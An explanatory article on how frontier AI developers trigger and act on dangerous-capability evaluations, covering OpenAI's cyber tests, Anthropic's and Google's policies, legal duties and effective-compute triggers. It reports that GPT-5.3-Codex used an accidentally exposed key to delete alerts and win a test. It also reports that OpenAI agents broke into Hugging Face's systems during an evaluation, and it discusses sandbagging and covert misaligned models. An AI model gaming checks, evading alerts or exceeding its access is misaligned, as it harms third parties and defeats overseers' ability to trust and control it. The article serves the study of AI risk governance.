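# Automated capability evaluations triggered by thresholds in frontier AI development

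## What a threshold-triggered evaluation is

Developers of the most capable AI systems, known in the industry as frontier models, test them for abilities that could help someone do harm on a large scale, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer networks. A threshold-triggered evaluation is a test of this kind that a developer commits in advance to run whenever a certain condition holds, and to act on if the model's score is high enough. Companies began to publish such commitments in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which itself tests other companies' models. Nine of the policies named levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards.

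Help with cyberattacks is a convenient example because OpenAI has published its definitions, many of its test results and its decisions for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September.

### From a danger to a test

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. It then describes the ability the model would need to do so. That description is a **capability threshold**, a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer says it must have stronger safeguards.

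For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws (zero-day exploits) in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, so these levels may change.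 Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser cyber level, which a model reaches when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

Nobody can directly measure "reasonably well-defended", but a developer can run a **capability evaluation**, a test of what a model can do when it has help to do its best. This help is called **elicitation** and consists of prompts, tools, extra training and a large amount of computing power. Without it, the test would understate what the model could do for a real attacker, who would push it as hard as possible. OpenAI therefore tests at the highest settings, with the best supporting software it has, on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, gave the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge. When the model gave up or asked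 for a hint, which its instructions forbade, Irregular told it to continue.

OpenAI treats the capability found in any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model, because the tools and techniques keep improving.

An evaluation always tests a **checkpoint**, a version of the model saved during or after training. The result applies only to that checkpoint and becomes outdated as training continues. A developer who reports that "the model" passed should be able to say which checkpoint it tested and how much the released version differs from it.

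### What starts a test, and what a score starts

The phrase "triggered by thresholds" can refer to two different events, and public discussion often runs them together.

A **trigger** is the condition that starts an evaluation. The most common trigger is the planned release of a new frontier model. OpenAI also tests when it changes how people can use an existing model (by letting customers retrain it, for instance), when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and when it builds an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with tools) for internal use that substantially extends what its systems can do. Google runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it starts with a simpler check at the end of a round of further training, comparing the new checkpoint with the last fully assessed one on measures such as size and general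 benchmark scores. It then runs a full assessment if the gain is material and could undermine its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Other developers' triggers include elapsed time and a rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

An **alert threshold** applies to the test's result. It is a score, set in advance, that signals that a model may be near or past a capability threshold. OpenAI calls it an "indicative threshold". On one biology test, for example, OpenAI set it at 36.4%, the score of a human expert at the 80th percentile. Google may base an alert threshold on expert judgement as well as scores, and uses it to warn that a model could reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. The gap Google leaves between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is its **safety buffer**. When a model reaches the alert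 threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes new protections, but if the model turns out to be far from that level, Google may only revise the alert threshold.

| | What it is | In the cyber example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A condition that starts an evaluation | OpenAI plans to release GPT-5.3-Codex | The automated tests run |
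| Alert threshold | A test score fixed in advance | The pass marks on three hacking tests | Closer study, or safeguards as a precaution |
| Capability threshold | A level of danger described in words | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The safeguards that the policy attaches to that level |

Anyone judging whether a company followed its procedure has to check the trigger and the alert threshold separately. A company can run every test on time but set its alert thresholds so high that no result reaches them, or choose its thresholds well but skip the test on the version it releases.

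### The chain from trigger to safeguards

Once a trigger has fired, four steps follow: automated tests, expert assessment, a decision and safeguards.

The **automated suite** is the set of tests that run and produce scores without a person at each step. OpenAI calls them "scalable evaluations". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, explains why the company chose the tests in that model's suite. OpenAI had looked at past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced and useful exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill.

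- In professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles, the model receives a Linux machine with common hacking tools and has to break a program, a cipher or a server to recover a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- CVE-Bench tests consistency. The model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code and without a description of the flaw. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges and measured how often a single attempt succeeded: 90%, against 87% for the predecessor.
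- The Cyber Range is an emulated network in which the model must plan and link several steps, such as stealing credentials from one machine in order to reach another. A scenario counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the alert threshold on all three evaluations. Any fixed threshold will separate some models that hardly differ. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough, for example, although the two models' scores on CVE-Bench differed by only three points.

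**Expert assessment** is slower work in which people check the automated suite's results. OpenAI calls these assessments "deep dives", and they include laboratory studies, tests by outside bodies and red-teaming, in which people try to cause harm with a model to find out what it could do. Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex fit that description. The model succeeded on average in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 53% at evading detection. But it failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out a multi-stage operation under realistic constraints. That failure is evidence against the model being able to automate attacks from end to end, and it conflicts with the automated scores.

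People make the decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more expert work. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, who decide. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High. But it also could not **rule out** High, meaning it could not show with confidence that the model was below the threshold, so it treated the model as High. If the policy had required proof of danger before any response, the same evidence would have led to no new safeguards.

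OpenAI launched the model with safeguards in place. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations for signs of attack planning, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity.

Astra went through the same chain at the Critical level, but the steps overlapped. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It immediately tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules, but continued testing. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious,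 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than the previous model, and it used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led work, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI formally classified the model as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes strengthened protections. The first safeguards came more than three weeks before the finding. Acting early has a drawback, because safeguards also affect harmless use. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

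### Why a test before release stopped being enough

A single round of tests before launch made sense when new abilities came with large training runs, which were rare. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests because progress in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Much of the gain now comes from post-training, the training a model receives after its main run. GPT-5.2-Codex was a version of GPT-5.2 adapted for programming, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* credited it with "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities", though it was still below OpenAI's High threshold. Scores can change a lot between releases. OpenAI's models went from 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive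 Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, and OpenAI first treated a model as High the following February. Experts cannot repeat a long study for every version at that pace.

Testing a model only before release also comes too late to prevent harm it causes while it is still inside the company. OpenAI's staff use new models for practical work before customers get them, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next. A model can do damage even at the research stage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any customer involvement. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety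 documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. The Critical threshold also requires testing during development, because it requires safeguards during development and the developer has to know by then that the model needs them.

### What the tests stand in for

Developers cannot let a model attack a real bank to see whether it gets in, so automated tests measure stand-ins for the danger. OpenAI calls these "proxies" in its definition of the tests.

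OpenAI called success on all three cyber tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High because each test has gaps. The capture-the-flag puzzles follow scripted paths and isolate single skills. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, not the deeper parts of an operating system, where a flaw would matter more. The Cyber Range has no defenders who might notice an intruder and react, and it is less cluttered than a network people have used for years, which makes the right path easier to spot.

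If that is right, the suite is better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. A model that fails any one of the tests lacks something that a serious attack requires, but a model that passes them all may or may not be dangerous. Ruling out danger this way assumes that future attacks will need the same three skills as past ones, and that the elicitation was good enough to bring out what the model can do. The first assumption extrapolates from incidents that mostly predate capable AI. If either assumption is wrong, a dangerous model could score low and be judged safe, and evaluators could not detect the mistake from the score alone.

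A pass can mislead as well. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off enough alarms that it should have lost. It then found a key in a log file that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, used it to delete the alerts and collected the flag. After OpenAI fixed the exposure, the model tried similar tricks and failed. The first result arguably showed a skill that an attacker would value, but not the one the scenario was built to measure.

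Expert assessment narrows the gap but does not close it. Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system were much closer to the real danger than any puzzle. But the Critical threshold requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI had to use its judgement to get from those two targets to "many", because no test score could have settled the question.

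## How the procedure is written into company policy and law

Before anyone tests a model, a written procedure has to specify which models and dangers it covers, who runs the tests, which document reports the results, who decides what happens next and by when, and how much of this the company publishes. If any of these points is vague, a company can follow its policy exactly and still miss a dangerous model.

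Google's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its second version since April 2025, sets out the company's own approach, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

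### The seven points in current policies

Policies differ most on models that a company uses itself but has not released. Google ties its full assessment to a new model's first outside release. OpenAI's governance framework covers released models, but covers internal ones only in some cases where the model might get around human oversight. Anthropic covers every public model and any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It covers other internal models only once it has determined that they could pose much greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either by automating research or through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). One of these other models therefore stays outside the procedure if Anthropic has underrated its risks or not yet assessed them.

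The lists of dangers differ too. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It treats less understood abilities, such as autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), as research topics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In 2025 OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A year later, harmful manipulation was one of the four risks in the governance framework. But OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release suits it better than testing before, so a danger can be on a company's list without any test for a threshold to trigger.

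Anthropic names four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. It does not list cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google both have thresholds for them.

Each danger needs a description precise enough to test against, and small changes in wording can affect which models meet the threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold for new weapons concerned damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026 it has included less severe damage, comparable to that of COVID-19, but the required ability is now more specific: the model's help must let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The same model could therefore meet the threshold in February but not in June, or the reverse.

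The point of comparison also matters, because if a company compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every release might look like a small improvement, even when the improvements added up to a large one. For known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

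Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. In February 2026, the company's policy required separate internal reviewers to look for gaps in the report, but by July the company promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from anyone at the company. At OpenAI, the preparedness team has been responsible for this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

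According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group bases its advice to the leadership on a report on the model's capabilities and a separate Safeguards Report on whether the protections work. Under the governance framework, OpenAI must also write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. This requirement is useful because a later reader can check whether any of those conditions has occurred, in which case the original reasoning no longer supports the approval.

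At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. But if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. The extra approval makes sense because that argument is the easiest one for a company in a race to make.

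Deadlines are the company commitments that readers can most easily check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no limit on how long Anthropic may take to make that determination.

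OpenAI tests covered models before deployment and decides every six months whether to update its report on the most capable ones. It can skip the update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European rules, or OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception is reasonable as long as the new model gets its own tests, but the old model may stay in use with an outdated report.

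OpenAI publishes test results with each frontier release, and Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions. Since a revision in July, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists. The same revision narrowed access inside the company. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to the full text, but now Anthropic has to show it to at least 200 employees and can give the rest a lightly redacted version. Its reason was that some information important to the assessment is too sensitive to share widely. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside body checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

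### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's written rules have fallen behind its practice. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Two weeks later, it still used the 2025 thresholds to classify Astra as Critical. It does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by mid-November.

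OpenAI has introduced new rules in blog posts, some of them more exact than anything in the framework. Since August, for example, the company has had to monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

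Other rules are looser. In November OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions to move a model from one stage to the next, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave the group oversight of the whole process. Anyone checking whether OpenAI followed its procedure now has to piece it together from a policy and several posts, and it is unclear which prevails where they differ.

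### Fixed tests or a reasoned case

Anthropic has changed its position twice on how precisely a policy should specify its tests. Its reasons and the objections to them apply to any company that writes such a procedure.

| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must produce | Results on tests named in advance | A reasoned case that the model is far enough from each capability threshold | A report on the overall risk from its models, and whether the benefits justify it |
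| How often | Every three months, or sooner after a large rise in compute | Every six months, or sooner after a large rise in compute | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | Do not train or deploy the model | Delay only in certain competitive situations |

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the most specific. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it matched levels of ability with levels of protection, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the next level of protection in place in time. It also set numbers for testing, such as 1% of compute for elicitation and a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale.

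Anthropic did not quite manage to follow it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and in the entry for October 2024 it admitted four lapses:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which the old text arguably required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
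- It had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to provide the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic concluded that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. The first two do look trivial. The other two are more serious because they bear on whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model. Anthropic could identify all four as lapses because the first policy was specific. For example, it set a deadline, which Anthropic missed by three days.

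The company instead made the second version more flexible. It argued that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or flag a model long before it was dangerous. Its best tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each set beforehand was impractical. Because of the three-month schedule, teams had run evaluations frequently when they should have been improving them. Nobody knew enough to say how large a buffer had to be, so the science didn't justify a figure as precise as sixfold.

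These are good reasons, and the second version was stricter in one respect. With fixed tests, a model counts as safe enough until it reaches a certain score. A reasoned case requires the developer to show that the model is far from the threshold, and a low score on an old test is not enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also retained the company's central public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

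A reasoned case that a model is below a threshold becomes harder to make as models approach it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In the same log entry, it acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published version 3 of its policy.

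#### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic gave a new reason for the third version of its policy. It argued that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and declined to commit to the industry-wide standard on its own.

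Anthropic's policy still commits it to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one company is careless. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in other cases, and the current text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. This only states an intention, and no one could show that Anthropic had broken it.

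Anthropic also gave up on specifying in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It said developers should make a strong argument for safety instead. The company acknowledged that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation.

#### What is in a risk report

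Anthropic's risk reports must cover the threat models, the evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and the remaining risk. They must also list noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report and explain any decision to use a risky new model internally between reports.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates the method. Anthropic defends eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, later ones cover the harm it expects from known and unknown misalignment, and the last is that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low. Under some claims it sets out narrower ones, with conclusions such as "somewhat unlikely". It then lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the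 company believes. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

This gives an expert far more to evaluate than a table of scores does. A reader can accept the first claim, reject the third and see whether the conclusion still holds. But the reader cannot use a rule that Anthropic set beforehand to determine that the model failed.

#### A threshold that kept moving

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write such a rule. In February 2026, Anthropic set it at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. The difference is large because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

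The July text gives two ways to meet the threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and it is plausible that much of the increase comes from automated research, so that progress seems likely to speed up further. The normal rate is the one Anthropic would expect without a significant AI contribution. Progress must also be twice as fast as in the best sustained period Anthropic has observed without such a contribution.

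In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, increasing effective compute ninefold. At double that rate, one year would contain two normal years of progress, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI does a large share of the research but overall progress holds steady or slows because other sources of progress are diminishing. It reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. It acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

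This difficulty had arisen in practice by November. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a system card judging that its newest model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns the company's expected rate of progress and the other a single model. But the distinction matters because Anthropic's promises to delay development, and its duty to get an outside review when it heavily redacts a risk report, both depend on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Informed readers can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought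 it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

#### Whether anyone can check the result

Critics of both companies object that the wording is too loose for outsiders to enforce. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clearer structure of OpenAI's 2025 version and its attention to misalignment during internal use. But the reviewer thought the document "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked. Without such a standard, a company can always report that its safeguards are sufficient.

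In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi recounts a related complaint from Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that version 3 abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered by listing things the company had done for safety, including supporting California's AI law and delaying its Mythos model. Zvi accepted that these had required substantial sacrifice. They are evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about safety, but a written policy is most needed when outsiders cannot rely on that concern, or when the leaders change.

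Version 3 does contain promises that an outsider can check. Anthropic sets itself public goals with target dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026, for example, it aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting around its own chemical and biological safeguards that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with the results of several months of bounties. The goal and the result are both clear, although Anthropic graded the result itself. The goal also concerned work that Anthropic wanted to finish, whereas the 2023 promise concerned when it would have to stop.

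The critics are right about what the later versions gave up, but going back to the 2023 rules would bring back their faults. A company could avoid much of the problem by naming its tests and alert thresholds in advance and publishing its reasons whenever it changed them. Anthropic objected to fixed tests partly because its board could not approve every change beforehand. A duty to explain changes afterwards would not require the board's prior approval, and it would let readers see whether a company had dropped a test shortly before a model failed it.

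### What the law adds

According to GovAI, companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. These laws now require developers to have a framework, though much of its content still comes from the developers themselves.

OpenAI's governance framework documents how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, as part of its compliance with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI also has to produce transparency reports on covered models and report critical safety incidents to the authorities. The company counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

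In Europe, the same document serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that accompanies the AI Act. OpenAI writes a safety and security report for each covered model and has to reassess the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Those grounds could include further training that materially changes the model's abilities, or a serious incident. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, and if it finds that it has not followed the code, it must draw up a plan to correct this. Its Irish subsidiary is legally responsible for compliance in the EU, and a separate company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible in California.

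These duties are firmest on paperwork and dates, and leave OpenAI more discretion over testing. Between full assessments, it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model, and it "may" seek input from outside experts. An auditor could establish that OpenAI had missed its annual review, but not that it had missed one of these optional evaluations.

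Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a compliance framework separate from its main policy. In the main policy, it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and it deals with SB 53's definition in the compliance framework. Calvin criticised the compliance framework as weaker and for containing no binding provisions on internal deployments. OpenAI similarly reserves its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Companies may reasonably fear that a voluntary promise becomes a liability once it is in a legal filing. Some of the most demanding commitments are therefore in documents that the companies can rewrite themselves, as Anthropic did five times between February and July 2026.

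## Choosing what starts an evaluation

A full assessment of a model's dangerous abilities can take a month, so a developer cannot run one on every checkpoint and needs a rule for when to test. Developers cannot know whether a model has become much more dangerous until they test it, so they base the rule on things that are easier to observe: the computing power that went into the model, the time since the last assessment, scores on quick tests, or a planned release. Dangerous abilities can grow while any one of these hardly changes, so developers usually combine several triggers.

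### Raw training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers have a good estimate of it before a run begins, because they have to reserve the chips, and they can work out roughly when the run will pass a given threshold. A compute trigger therefore covers big new training runs and gives evaluators time to prepare.

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models a law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. If a developer's largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they will cross the Californian threshold about 17 months after the European one. Crossing either threshold brings a model under that law, but the developer's own framework then largely determines when the model is tested.

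A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as the industry grows. The independent experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice assumed its obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that 10²⁵ FLOP might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, since some estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years. They suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or look into thresholds based on capability.

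The opposite error, failing to evaluate a capable model, is worse for safety. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a two-year-old model with a ninth of the compute. A training run of about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the European threshold of 10²⁵, would then match a model that had just reached it two years earlier.

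Training compute is also a poor guide to distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs and can acquire much of its ability with relatively little training compute. It also doesn't reflect any gains from giving a finished model better tools or more time on each problem.

### Effective compute

Effective compute corrects for better algorithms. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines it in a footnote. An increase of K means that a pretrained model's performance on the relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have if the developer had multiplied the baseline model's training compute by K. (A pretrained model is one that has been through its main training run but not the further training that usually follows.)

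In symbols, let C₀ be the baseline model's training compute, and let S(C) be the score that the baseline's training method would reach with compute C. If the new model scores s, then K is the number for which

S(K × C₀) = s.

To find K, a developer can train a series of smaller models with the old method, plot their scores against compute and extend the curve past the baseline. If the new model used twice the baseline's compute but scores what the curve predicts for six times the baseline's compute, K is 6. The extra compute accounts for a factor of 2, and better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 3.

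Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic had to fully assess a model once it reached a K of 4 on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. The baseline was the last fully assessed model, so a series of small gains could still trigger an assessment. If three successive versions each improved by a factor of 1.6, the third would be about 4.1 times the baseline (1.6³) and would need the full tests. If Anthropic had compared each version only with the one before, each would have had a K of 1.6 and none would have needed them.

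#### How often the trigger fires

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. The two effects multiply, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The time t, in years, that it takes to grow fourfold is given by 15ᵗ = 4, so

t = ln 4 / ln 15 ≈ 0.51,

or about six months.

Both growth rates are rough assumptions. A developer can count its own computing power, but it has to infer algorithmic progress from its models' performance, and the estimate depends on which tasks it measures. An industry-wide rate may also be wrong for a particular company. The table shows how many months each trigger would take to fire at 15-fold growth and at the two rates in Anthropic's example of automated research, which are ninefold a year at normal speed and 81-fold a year at double speed.

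| Yearly growth in effective compute | 2x trigger | 4x trigger | 6x trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold (3 × 3) | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 15-fold (5 × 3) | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 81-fold (9 × 9) | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

The interval depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, so a fairly large error in the rate changes it only modestly. Going from 9-fold to 15-fold growth shortens the 4x interval by about a month and a half. An effective-compute trigger also fires more often when progress speeds up, without anyone revising the policy.

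These are averages, but a company's effective compute rises in jumps. A model at the start of a training run is weaker than the last model the company tested, but by the end it may be many times more capable. Anthropic therefore planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so that an evaluation could start partway through a run.

Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. If a model needed stronger security than the company had, it would pause any training run that reached the same effective compute as that model. If an assessment found a model just below a capability threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the stronger safeguards were ready.

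#### What effective compute misses

Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets, in subjects such as coding and science. An average can hide a large gain in one dangerous area. If a model improves eightfold in one of four equally weighted areas and twofold in the other three, averaging the logarithms gives an overall gain of about 2.8x, well short of 4x. Calculating K separately for each danger would avoid this, but each estimate would rest on fewer tests and be noisier.

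The curve is another source of error because the developer has to extend it to amounts of compute it never used with the old method. A small mistake in the slope can change K considerably. Scores near the top of a test make K even harder to estimate, because the curve is almost flat there and a wide range of K values fits the same score. A sudden jump in a dangerous ability would not follow the curve. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic judged that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale for the time being, but thought it might need better quantitative predictions later.

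Anthropic called effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Companies also define it differently. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google described effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, the amount of training data, algorithmic progress and compute. It aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which it thought corresponded to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. (Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so if both grow equally, a sixfold increase in compute multiplies each by √6, or about 2.4.) Google's 6x rule was not necessarily 1.5 times as loose as Anthropic's 4x rule, because the two companies may have calculated different increases in effective compute for the same model.

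OpenAI set the lowest compute threshold. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) committed to running its evaluations before, during and after training, as often as necessary to catch any "non-trivial capability change". That included whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the doubling rule alone would have required a round of tests about every three months.

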